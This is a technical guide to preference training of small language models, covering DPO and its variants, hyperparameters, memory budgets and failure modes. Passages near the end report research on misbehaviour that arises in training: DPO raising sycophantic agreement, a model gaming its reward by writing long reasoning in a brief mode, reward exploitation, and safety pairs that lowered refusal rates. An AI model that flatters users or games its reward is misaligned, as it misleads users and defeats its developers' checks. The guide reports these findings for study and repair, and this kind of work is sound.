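Suppose a team wants a small model to write short Python functions. One prompt asks for a function that returns the largest number in a non-empty list called `xs`. The team collects four answers, two of which contain mistakes that Cai and colleagues use as examples. It then runs each answer on the lists [2, 7, 4], [−3, −1] and [5].

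| Source | Answer | Results | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | `return max(xs)` | 7, −1, 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Small model | `return sorted(xs)[-1]` | 7, −1, 5 | 3 of 3 |
| Small model | `return max(0, max(xs))` | 7, 0, 5 | 2 of 3 |
| Smaller model | `return min(xs)` | 2, −3, 5 | 1 of 3 |

The team uses `sorted(xs)[-1]` as the chosen answer and `min(xs)` as the rejected one. The tests confirm the label, and the rejected answer is a real attempt at the task. The chosen answer also comes from the small model, which offsets other pairs in which the teacher's answer is chosen. The version with the extra zero fails only on lists of negative numbers. Cai's results suggest that such a near miss would help less as a rejected answer, but the team should include some pairs like it if the model often makes this mistake.

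The team should throw out a pair that marks `max(xs)` as better than `sorted(xs)[-1]`. Both answers are correct, and a judge that has to pick one may pick the shorter. DPO would then make a correct answer less likely. The pair would make sense only if the criteria included speed, since sorting a long list takes more time than finding its maximum.

A prompt that asks for "the biggest item" in a list of words is ambiguous. One answer might return the longest word and another the last in alphabetical order, and each would be right under one reading. The team should discard the pair, rewrite the prompt to make the meaning clear, and sample new answers.

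## Running the training

A preference run requires the finished pairs, a model to train and a frozen reference model. In most published recipes for small models, the trained model and the reference both start as the same SFT checkpoint, so a weak checkpoint gives the run both a poor starting point and a poor reference.

### The supervised checkpoint

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook*, an account of how the company trained its 3-billion-parameter model SmolLM3, says that almost every effective pipeline begins with SFT because most pretrained models are too unrefined for more advanced methods. One reason, which follows from the formula for the DPO optimum, is that DPO reweights answers the reference model already gives, and a pretrained model puts much of its probability on text that isn't a reply, such as a list of further questions. The preference pairs do little to correct this,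 because both answers in a pair are usually well-formed replies and the format they share largely cancels out of the margin. This is probably why Zephyr struggled with the format of a conversation after DPO without SFT.

Reinforcement learning depends on the starting point in the same way. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) compares three versions of each model: the untuned one, one whose SFT favored a target answer, and one whose SFT suppressed it. Before reinforcement learning, the untuned Qwen2-1.5B produced the target 0.3 percent of the time, the favorable SFT version 8.0 percent, and the unfavorable one 0.0 percent. With Qwen3-1.7B, reinforcement learning succeeded from the favorable SFT checkpoint and failed completely from the unfavorable one. SFT can be skipped if the untuned model sometimes succeeds and a program can check its answers. For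 example, the Allen Institute trained the RL-Zero version of Olmo 3 7B with reinforcement learning alone (*Represented but misread*, 2026).

The amount of SFT varies widely. Hugging Face's first test mixture for SmolLM3 had 96,555 examples, and a run took at most 90 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. The final mixture had 1.8 billion tokens, and the team trained on it for four epochs, according to the release announcement, *SmolLM3* (2025). *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), which covers Liquid AI's models of 350 million to 8 billion parameters, gives 5.39 million examples and three epochs for all but the largest model. These models are general assistants, and a narrow task needs far less SFT.

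Whether more SFT still helps is a better guide to when to stop than the number of examples. Training SmolLM3 on the test mixture for five epochs instead of one raised its average score by a few points and nearly doubled its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. By contrast, a checkpoint in *Olmo 3* got worse with further SFT but better with DPO. A team can move on to preference tuning once the model replies in the right format, ends its answers by itself, and no longer improves on held-out tasks after another round of SFT on the team's best demonstrations.

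Somebody should also talk to the model before moving on. SmolLM3's early scores looked fine, but it ignored every request to play a character. A fault in the data processing had deleted the system message (the developer's standing instructions) from every training example, and fixing it didn't change the benchmark scores.

The software should compute the SFT loss only on the answers, so that the model doesn't learn to write users' messages. This raised SmolLM3's scores by a few points, mostly on IFEval. The software can also pack several short examples into one long sequence, which made training three to five times as fast. But packing means fewer updates per epoch, and on this small dataset it lowered the model's IFEval score considerably. With only a few thousand demonstrations, it is probably better not to use packing.

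The finished SFT checkpoint also serves as the reference model, so the margin measures only what preference training has changed. If the reference were the pretrained model, the margin would also include everything SFT had changed, and beta would keep the model close to one that can't hold a conversation. Liquid AI also moves the checkpoint toward the preferred answers during SFT. Chosen answers from existing preference data make up 8.2 percent of the SFT mixture for its smaller models.

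### Choosing a loss

DPO has many variants. The table covers five that small-model developers often consider.

| Loss | What it changes | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | Aims for a fixed gap between the two answers instead of an ever larger one | Pairs |
| KTO | Judges each answer separately as good or bad | Single answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down |
| ORPO | Adds a penalty on rejected answers to the SFT loss and drops the reference model | Pairs whose chosen answers are worth imitating |
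| SimPO | Drops the reference model, averages log-probability over tokens and requires a minimum lead | Pairs |
| APO | Controls the chosen and rejected answers' changes separately | Pairs |

The IPO loss is (*h* − 1/(2β))², where *h* is how much the log-probability gap between the preferred and rejected responses has grown relative to the reference model. With β at 0.1, the loss is lowest when *h* is 5, and it is the same when *h* is 8 as when *h* is 2.

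APO comes in several forms. The one that Hugging Face and Liquid AI describe is APO-zero, whose loss, leaving out length normalization, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma(r_c) + \sigma(r_r), \qquad r = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

with *r*<sub>c</sub> for the chosen and *r*<sub>r</sub> for the rejected answer. DPO always pushes the two answers with equal force, but here each has its own weight, which shrinks as that answer moves away from its starting probability. In the earlier example with beta at 0.1, the chosen answer had gained 5 in log-probability and the rejected one had lost 25. DPO's weight was then 0.05 for both. APO-zero's weights would be 0.24 for the chosen answer and 0.07 for the rejected one, so most of the remaining effort would go into making the good answer more likely.

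Li ran the broadest test of such variants on a small model. Li trained the 1.5B Qwen 2.5 model on the grade-school mathematics problems five times with each of 20 losses, including DPO itself. The models trained with DPO solved 49.8 percent of the problems on average. When 19 alternatives are compared with DPO, at least one is likely to look better by chance, so Li required a *p*-value below 0.05/19, or 0.0026, before calling a difference real.

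| Loss | Difference from DPO (points) | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | +4.1 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | +3.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | +2.6 | 0.061 |
| KTO | +0.7 | 0.62 |
| APO | −1.7 | 0.32 |
| SimPO | −11.5 | below 0.0001 |

No variant was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that practitioners can safely use plain DPO, which is reasonable advice, but the test doesn't prove that the losses are equally good. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs. With five runs each, an equally variable variant would have to beat DPO by about 6 points to count as significantly better, so the test could easily miss a real gain of 3 or 4 points. For 12 of the variants, the final training loss was identical across all five seeds. This suggests that the sampling fault behind Li's identical 7B runs affected this test too, and that the repeated runs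 weren't fully independent.

Li also left each method's settings untuned, which may have hurt SimPO most. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log \pi(y_c \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log \pi(y_r \mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where |*y*| is the number of tokens and γ the required lead. With the values Li lists, 0.1 for beta and 0.5 for γ, the chosen answer meets the requirement only when its average log-probability per token is 5 higher than the rejected answer's. Its tokens would have to be about 150 times as probable on average, which is nearly impossible when both answers are fluent. No reference model limits how far the model goes in trying. The same settings did well at 7B, so they can't be the whole explanation.

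No method wins consistently in other results either. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, SimPO had the best MT-Bench score of six methods on Llama-3.2-3B, at 6.62, and the worst on SmolLM3-3B, at 4.59. Hugging Face chose APO-zero for SmolLM3 after it raised IFEval by 15 to 20 points over the SFT checkpoint and did best on tests outside the training data. It's sensible to start with DPO and try one alternative if there's time. A team with only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may not have the pairs that the other methods need, in which case KTO is the better starting point.

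### Learning rate and epochs

The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Preference training usually needs a much lower one than SFT. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the rates for OLMo 2 1B, and *WildTrace* (2026) gives them for a rerun of the Olmo 3 7B recipe.

| Run | SFT rate | Preference rate | SFT rate divided by preference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
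| OLMo 2 1B | 3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 2.5 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 12 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 2 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 20 |
| LFM2, 350M to 8B | 3 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 8 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 38 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 80 |
| Li, 0.5B to 7B | 1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>−6</sup> | 1 |

SFT has a natural stopping point because the probability of a demonstrated token can't exceed 1. DPO also lowers the probability of rejected answers, and a log-probability has no lower limit, so a step that is too large can do more harm. Hugging Face tried learning rates from 10<sup>−7</sup> to 10<sup>−5</sup> on SmolLM3. A rate about ten times smaller than the SFT rate improved the model both with and without extended reasoning, while higher rates made its reasoning worse. The developers recommend trying rates 5 to 20 times smaller than the SFT rate. LFM2 and Olmo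 3 used preference rates even further below their SFT rates, so it is worth trying a value below that range too.

Preference training most often runs for one epoch. OLMo 2 1B and Olmo 3 were trained for one, LFM2 for two and Li's models for three. More pairs don't always help. SmolLM3's results were stable between 2,000 and 340,000 pairs, but its extended reasoning got worse beyond 100,000. The Olmo team tunes the number of pairs because it found that stopping early was important.

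### Beta and length normalization

Published values of beta range from 0.01 to 5, which looks like wild disagreement. Much of it comes from two different ways of computing the margin. Plain DPO adds up the log-probability changes over all the tokens in an answer. Length-normalized DPO takes the average per token:

$$m_{\text{norm}} = \beta\left[\frac{1}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{1}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right].$$

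In length-normalized DPO, a beta of 5 has the same effect as 0.01 in plain DPO if both answers have 500 tokens, or 0.1 if both have 50. LFM2 used 5 with length normalization, as did Djuhera and colleagues for seven of eight models between 1 and 8 billion parameters. They used 0.5 for the eighth, OLMo 2 1B. Copying a beta value from one formula to the other ruins a run. In plain DPO with a beta of 5, a log-probability gap of 1 cuts a pair's weight to 0.007, so training almost stops.

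Normalization also keeps the model from lowering the loss through length alone. Suppose training raises the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.01. A chosen answer of 200 tokens gains 2 and a rejected answer of 50 tokens gains 0.5, so the plain DPO loss falls even though the model has not learned which answer is better. The normalized margin stays at zero because both answers gain 0.01 per token. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) uses the normalized loss on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for this reason, since length alone could otherwise have separated the chosen answers from the rejected ones in its 447 pairs about style. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO* (2024), normalization made answers 15.9 percent shorter on average than plain DPO did, without an apparent loss of quality. SimPO made them 22.9 percent shorter.

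For SmolLM3, Hugging Face tried betas from 0.01 to 0.99 and got the best results at 0.1. Lower values left the model worse than its SFT checkpoint. In the formula, a lower beta lets the model move further from the reference, although the playbook describes the opposite. Mahadik and colleagues got their best combined scores on Qwen3 models with a beta of 0.01. Beta and the learning rate both affect how far a model moves, so a beta that works with a low learning rate may be too low with a high one, and it makes sense to tune the two together. Testing three learning rates with three betas takes nine runs. DPO on a 1.5B model took Li about 20 minutes on one H100, so nine runs on a dataset of that size would take about three hours.

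### An added SFT term

Developers can add an SFT loss on the chosen answers to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_c).$$

The added term works against likelihood displacement because the loss now rises when the chosen answer becomes less likely. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* describes such a term in a run with only 549 training pairs. Of these, 171 concerned correct use of software tools and the rest concerned style.

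Adding an SFT loss to DPO, weighted by λ, is useful when the chosen answers are better than what the model writes, as with a strong teacher or careful human edits, but it can do harm when they are worse. Geng and colleagues' 8B Llama, for example, got much worse after SFT on the chosen answers in pairs from weak models. The added loss would have caused some of the same damage, so λ should be small or zero for such pairs.

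### LoRA or full training

LoRA freezes a weight matrix and trains two narrow matrices whose product is added to it. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million weights, and LoRA at rank 16 trains 16 × (2,048 + 2,048) = 65,536 weights, or 1.6 percent as many. Li used rank 16, and *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* used rank 8. LoRA made little difference in Li's 3B runs, but the task was narrow. A model that has to learn a lot of new material may need more trainable weights.

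With LoRA, the reference model takes almost no extra memory, because switching off the added matrices restores the frozen weights. But if SFT also used LoRA and the team continues training the same matrices, switching them off restores the pretrained model, not the SFT checkpoint. To avoid this, the team can merge the SFT matrices into the weights first or, as in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, keep a frozen copy of them as the reference.

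### The memory budget

Full training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the weight, two for the gradient, four for a more precise master copy of the weight, and eight for the two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimizer. A frozen model needs only the two bytes per parameter for its weights. The table uses these figures to estimate memory for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, including a reward model and critic of the same size where PPO needs them.

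| Training | Trained (GB) | Frozen (GB) | Total (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| DPO | 24 | 3 (reference) | 27 |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| PPO | 48 (model and critic) | 6 (reference and reward model) | 54 |
| DPO with LoRA, 20 million trained weights | 0.3 | 3 | 3.3 |

Because the reference model and the pairs never change, the software can run the model over the dataset once, save two reference probabilities per pair and remove the model from memory. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) lists the Allen Institute's DPO script for OLMo 2, `dpo_tune_cache.py`, which is named after this caching.

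These totals leave out activations, the intermediate results that the software keeps for computing gradients. Activations take more memory as answers get longer or more numerous, and DPO processes two answers for every prompt. With a vocabulary of 150,000, the scores over the vocabulary alone take 1.2 GB for an answer of 2,048 tokens at four bytes per score, or about 2.5 GB for a pair, unless the software computes them in pieces. Reinforcement learning also needs memory to generate answers, and Li gave each such run two GPUs instead of one.

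Full SFT of a 7-billion-parameter model needs 112 GB, more than an 80 GB H100 holds, so Li switched to LoRA at that size. Liquid AI instead divided the gradients, master weights and optimizer averages among eight GPUs. Each GPU then holds 2 + 14/8 = 3.75 bytes per parameter, or about 26 GB for a 7B model.

Dropping the master copy saves memory but is risky at the low learning rates that DPO needs. The two-byte format, bfloat16, keeps only two or three significant digits. Near a weight of 0.02, neighboring values are about 0.0001 apart, but an Adam step at a rate of 10<sup>−6</sup> changes the weight by roughly 0.000001, so the change is lost in rounding. Hugging Face had a related problem while training SmolLM3 on additional reasoning text, when a software fault kept the weights and gradients in bfloat16 and made training numerically unstable.

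### Recipes that stop at preferences

Hugging Face trained SmolLM3, released in July 2025, without reinforcement learning. After pretraining, the team trained the model on 140 billion tokens of step-by-step reasoning, then ran supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by anchored preference optimization (APO). For answers without extended reasoning, the preference pairs came from the Tülu 3 dataset. For answers with extended reasoning, the team paired responses from Qwen3-32B with responses from Qwen3-0.6B.

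The reasoning text helped most on hard problems. In a test with the small SFT mixture, it nearly tripled the extended-reasoning scores on AIME 2025 and LiveCodeBench. The training also made the model worse at handling long documents. Most of the damage came from the reasoning stage, although the APO data was also limited to 24,000 tokens. The developers repaired this without further training by averaging the weights of several APO checkpoints, then combining the result with an earlier checkpoint that was good at long documents, in proportions of 0.9 and 0.1.

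LFM2 also went through SFT, preference training and merging. For its preference data, Liquid AI sampled five answers to each prompt from the SFT checkpoint and added the existing answers from about a million conversations. AI judges scored all the answers, and the best and worst for each prompt became a pair. When answers tied, Liquid AI favored the model's own. It also had a larger model revise the chosen answers to follow instructions better. About 700,000 conversations remained after filtering. Liquid AI used the same recipe for models as small as 350 million parameters, so preference training is evidently practical at that size.

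### What reinforcement learning adds

The Allen Institute published scores for Olmo 3 7B after each stage of training. The Instruct version answers directly, while the Think version writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Benchmark | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: final | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 | 94.4 | 92.4 | 95.1 |
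| AIME 2025 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
| LiveCodeBench | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

For the Instruct model, DPO nearly doubled the chat score on AlpacaEval and produced more than half of the total gain on MATH. Reinforcement learning produced all of the improvement in code and most of the improvement on IFEval, but slightly reduced chat quality. For the Think model, the improvement in code came from DPO, while reinforcement learning raised the IFEval score by 12 points after DPO had lowered it by 2. Reinforcement learning was therefore most clearly better at improving how well the models followed checkable instructions, which its reward measured directly.

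The team also tested whether it could skip DPO. On a subset of the benchmarks, the Think model averaged 70.1 after SFT, 72.7 after DPO, 71.9 after reinforcement learning without DPO, and 74.1 after both. These are single runs, but they suggest that DPO gives reinforcement learning a better starting point. Given up to 32 tries per problem, the DPO version also solved more AIME problems than the SFT version, so DPO did more than raise the success rate on problems the model could already solve.

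*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that Olmo 3 7B agreed sycophantically more than twice as often after DPO, and that reinforcement learning didn't undo this. Preference pairs from a stronger and a weaker Qwen model caused more sycophantic agreement than pairs judged by GPT-4.1.

Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion parameters, offers another stage-by-stage record, which Hugging Face reproduces in its playbook.

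| After this stage | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0 | 71.8 | 36.9 |
| Further training on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 30.0 | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 43.3 | 89.3 | 48.3 |
| DPO on sampled solutions | 50.0 | 93.6 | 49.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 57.5 | 94.6 | 52.0 |

The two stages of imitation account for 33 of the 47.5 points gained on AIME, and DPO and reinforcement learning account for about 7 each. The test has only 30 problems, so DPO's gain amounts to two problems. The gain on MATH-500 is stronger evidence that DPO helped, but it added almost nothing on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

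Reinforcement learning takes far more compute than DPO because the model has to write new answers throughout training. For the Think model, whose answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, the Allen Institute used seven machines to generate text and two to train. The run took about 15 days, and a later replication with faster software took six.

After SmolLM3's release, Hugging Face returned to reinforcement learning and trained the model on mathematics problems with known answers. This nearly doubled the AIME 2025 score that APO had reached without extended reasoning, but at first the model achieved the gain by writing long chains of reasoning in the mode that was supposed to be brief. The developers added a penalty for long answers, which worked best with a limit of 2,500 to 3,000 tokens. They haven't found a stable way to train the brief and extended reasoning modes together.

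### Changing the order of the stages

Two newer recipes put preference training after the first round of reinforcement learning. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an 8B model that went through SFT and reinforcement learning before online DPO, in which the model writes new answers for comparison during training. The developers took the prompts from Olmo 3's preference data and discarded the answers. They gave the 70B version a round of ordinary DPO first, but not the 8B version. Preference training here is used to adjust truthfulness, helpfulness and honesty after the model has learned to solve problems.

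NVIDIA replaced DPO altogether. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives the order as SFT, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and then checkable answers again. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for any one token, so it runs like a small model but needs the training memory of a large one. A team with a single GPU can't copy this recipe, but it can still mix all its tasks from the start, as NVIDIA did after finding that training on one kind of task at a time often caused losses on other tasks that it couldn't reverse. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) adds that mixing made the models less likely to exploit flaws in the reward. The Olmo team saw a similar loss on a smaller scale when reinforcement learning on IFEval-style constraints alone lowered the AlpacaEval score.

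Olmo 3's reinforcement learning also leaves out the KL penalty and the reference model it requires. In the RLHF Book's *Q&A 3*, Lambert agrees with a reader's explanation that a program checking the answer is harder to exploit than a reward model, so there is less need to keep the trained model close to the reference model. That reasoning doesn't apply to tone or helpfulness, where the reward still depends on somebody's judgment.

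Small groups can now run the full sequence. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* describes how one researcher trained a 3B Llama 3.2 base model on additional reasoning text, then applied SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning, all on a single machine within weeks.

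## Signs of failure and what to do about them

Preference training can damage a small model even while the loss falls and the margin grows as intended. A team should therefore also record the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers separately, both for training pairs and for some held-out pairs, and read the model's answers at every checkpoint.

### Chosen answers that become less likely

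The loss can fall during training even as the chosen answer becomes less likely. This is called likelihood displacement, and it appears in the training log as falling log-probabilities for both answers, with the rejected answer's falling faster. For example, if beta is 0.1 and training has lowered the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and the rejected answer's by 15, the gap is 13 and the margin is 1.3. The loss is then 0.241, well below its starting value of 0.693, but the chosen answer is only about one seventh as likely as before. Lambert describes likelihood displacement in a DPO run on a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model.

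Some decline in the probability of the chosen answers is normal. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that win rates rose at first, while the chosen answers were losing probability, and dropped only later. The reference model has usually been through SFT on the chosen answers, so they resemble its own output. As preference training moves the model away from the reference, it gives the reference model's typical answers less probability on average, so the chosen answers become less probable too.

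Whether the decline does harm depends on which answers gain the lost probability. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call displacement benign if those answers are as good as the chosen one and catastrophic if they are much worse. They produced both kinds in training runs that each used a single prompt, asking whether the model agreed with a statement, and two one-word answers. The table shows how far the chosen word's probability fell during DPO, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

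| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, and a variant of No |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah, and variants of No |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never, and variants of Sure |

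Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can make it say "Yes". The model scores a word by multiplying each number in its internal state by the matching number in a list stored for that word, then adding the products. Suppose one number in each list measures agreement, at +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", and the lists for "No" and "Never" are otherwise identical. Training then pushes the internal state toward agreement, because the two lists differ only in that number. Each unit of movement lowers the score of "Never" by 2 and the score of "No" by 1, which widens the gap as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 1.

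For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES. If *h*<sub>c,*k*</sub> is the internal state from which the model predicts token *k* of the chosen answer, and *h*<sub>r,*k*</sub> the same for the rejected answer, then

$$\text{CHES} = \Big\langle \sum_k h_{c,k},\; \sum_k h_{r,k} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h_{c,k} \Big\|^2,$$

where the angle brackets multiply two lists entry by entry and add up the results. A high score means that the model represents the two answers in much the same way. Length also affects it. If every state were the same list of length 1, a 50-token chosen answer and an 80-token rejected one would score 50 × 80 − 50² = 1,500, while swapping them would give −2,400. The team therefore used a version corrected for length when filtering data.

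Razin and colleagues tested the score by training models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs. The higher a group's score, the more probability its chosen answers lost, and in the lowest-scoring groups the chosen answers gained some. Earlier work had suggested spotting risky pairs by the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, but that number didn't predict the losses.

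### When safety training reduces refusals

The same team then trained two assistants to refuse unsafe requests. For each request, they sampled two answers from the model and labeled a refusal as preferred over a harmful answer. If both answers were refusals or both were harmful, a reward model picked the preferred one. DPO on these pairs instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts, from 80.5 to 54.8 percent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 percent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates fell by similar amounts on new prompts.

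The models already refused most requests, so more than 70 percent of the pairs contained two refusals. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the probability of the other, and harmful answers became more likely. Training only on pairs of two harmful answers caused a similar drop.

Training only on the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores raised refusal rates instead. Keeping up to 15 percent also worked. Computing the scores takes only one pass of the model over the data, so the main drawback is losing the discarded pairs. A rule that follows from these results and takes less work is to keep only pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer. Sampling more answers per prompt makes such pairs easier to find. This may partly explain why Wang and colleagues made models safer by pairing each model's best answer with its worst.

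Adding an SFT term to the loss also prevented the drop in refusals, but it raised refusal rates less than filtering did. It also doesn't guarantee that the model keeps its abilities. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* describes a run with such a term in which the chosen answers' log-probabilities stayed almost flat, and more than 96 percent of the margin came from lowering those of the rejected answers. The model still lost 30 points on one task. The study didn't include a run without the term, so the cause of that loss is unclear.

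*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that several groups found DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. It points out that only a few answers to such a problem are correct. If training lowers the probability of a correct solution, that probability is therefore likely to go to a wrong one. Removing near-duplicate pairs is easier to try first than a new loss, such as those proposed in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026).

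SFT doesn't show this fault on its own demonstrations, because its only objective is to raise their probability. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland) found that the log-probability of demonstrations rose throughout SFT.

### Probability that collects on the model's favorite tokens

Ren and Sutherland give a complementary account of where the lost probability goes. DPO runs the SFT step in reverse on the rejected answer, which lowers the rejected token's score and raises the scores of the other tokens. The token that was already most likely gets the largest increase.

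The table shows this calculation for one position in a rejected answer, after the two answers diverge, where token A is the model's most likely token. Each result comes from a single large step that changes every score by twice the gradient.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
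| D | 0.01 | under 0.001 | 0.01 |

Token D had only 1 percent of the probability, but pushing it down also more than halved the probabilities of B and C. Nearly all the probability went to A. Pushing down A instead spread probability over the other tokens. Ren and Sutherland call the concentration on A the squeezing effect, and show that it is strongest when the rejected token was already unlikely. Rejected tokens are often unlikely in off-policy data because another model wrote the rejected answers.

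In experiments with 5,000 training examples on Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and Qwen1.5 models of 0.5 and 1.8 billion, DPO lowered the probability of the chosen answers, the rejected answers and paraphrases of both. The model's most likely tokens gained probability. Their log-probabilities, summed over the positions of the chosen answer, rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. During SFT, the total log-probability of the demonstrations rose more slowly, from −130 to −90.

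A model's most likely tokens don't necessarily make a good answer. They may reflect patterns it learned before preference training, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is why some models start repeating phrases after DPO. A team can check for this by logging the log-probability of the most likely tokens alongside that of the chosen answers. If the first rises steeply while the second falls, training is reinforcing the earlier patterns instead of the preferred answers.

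One paper's remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO pushes them down. With ChatGPT as the judge, the resulting model won 47 percent of comparisons with an ordinary SFT model before DPO. After both models had been through four epochs of DPO, it won 69 percent. With Claude as the judge, the figures were 47 and 60 percent. The method needs about twice as much SFT data and produces a slightly worse SFT checkpoint. It makes sense only if the rejected answers are acceptable, because the model first learns to imitate them.

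Ren and Sutherland also found that displacement got worse when the model had more SFT before DPO, which is a reason to stop SFT once it no longer helps. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) instead proposes a remedy in the optimizer, which looks for solutions that still work well when the token scores change slightly.

### Over-optimization

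A model that keeps moving away from its reference usually gets better for a while and then worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this for methods that use a reward model, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model in place of human judges and trained a second on its labels. When they optimized a language model too hard for the second reward model's score, its score from the first eventually fell, because the second had learned to match the first only imperfectly.

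DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in 2024. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and a third direct method, SLiC, with seven values of beta for each. GPT-4 judged the summaries. The win rates fitted a curve from Gao and colleagues' work:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

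where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the data. With *a* at 2 and *b* at 1, for example, quality peaks at 2.7 when the KL divergence is 7.4, and is back at zero when the divergence reaches 55.

With the same settings, the 1B model moved much further from its reference than the larger models did, scored lower, and began to over-optimize almost immediately. The 6.9B model was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no over-optimization. Even at 6.9B, though, most runs with a weak constraint peaked within the first quarter of an epoch. Similar trends appeared with Gemma 2 2B and with dialogue data.

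Rafailov and colleagues explain how this can happen without a reward model. Suppose the reference model finds answers A and B equally likely, and the dataset contains one label that prefers A to B and another that prefers B to A. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B remain equally likely. That is true if each keeps a probability of 0.5, but also if both fall almost to zero and an answer C, which nobody judged, gets nearly all the probability. Real datasets cover a tiny share of the possible answers, so the loss leaves much of the model's probability distribution undetermined.

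Failure is hard to detect from the training log. In these experiments, neither the DPO loss nor the share of pairs the model ranked correctly was closely related to its win rate. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) reports that checkpoints with a higher loss on held-out pairs tended to have better win rates, and that stopping when this loss was lowest picked a worse model. The paper concludes that early stopping isn't an option, because nobody can monitor the win rate during training.

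A team with an AI judge can use it to compare answers at checkpoints during training. Judging four checkpoints on 500 prompts, with both orders of the answers, takes 4,000 verdicts, which costs $80 at 2 cents each. The margin of error is about 4 points, small enough to detect a serious decline. The first checkpoint should come no later than a quarter of the way through the epoch.

Later work has confirmed the pattern and tried to reduce it. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes humped performance curves as common to direct methods, and reports better results at the same KL divergence from adapting the strength of the penalty. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) tests its method on the Reddit task again. The method kept improving or held steady in later epochs, after the alternatives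 had peaked, and stayed much closer to the reference model. The 2026 paper on early stopping instead trains several LoRA adapters on one shared model, which adds little memory but requires training every adapter.

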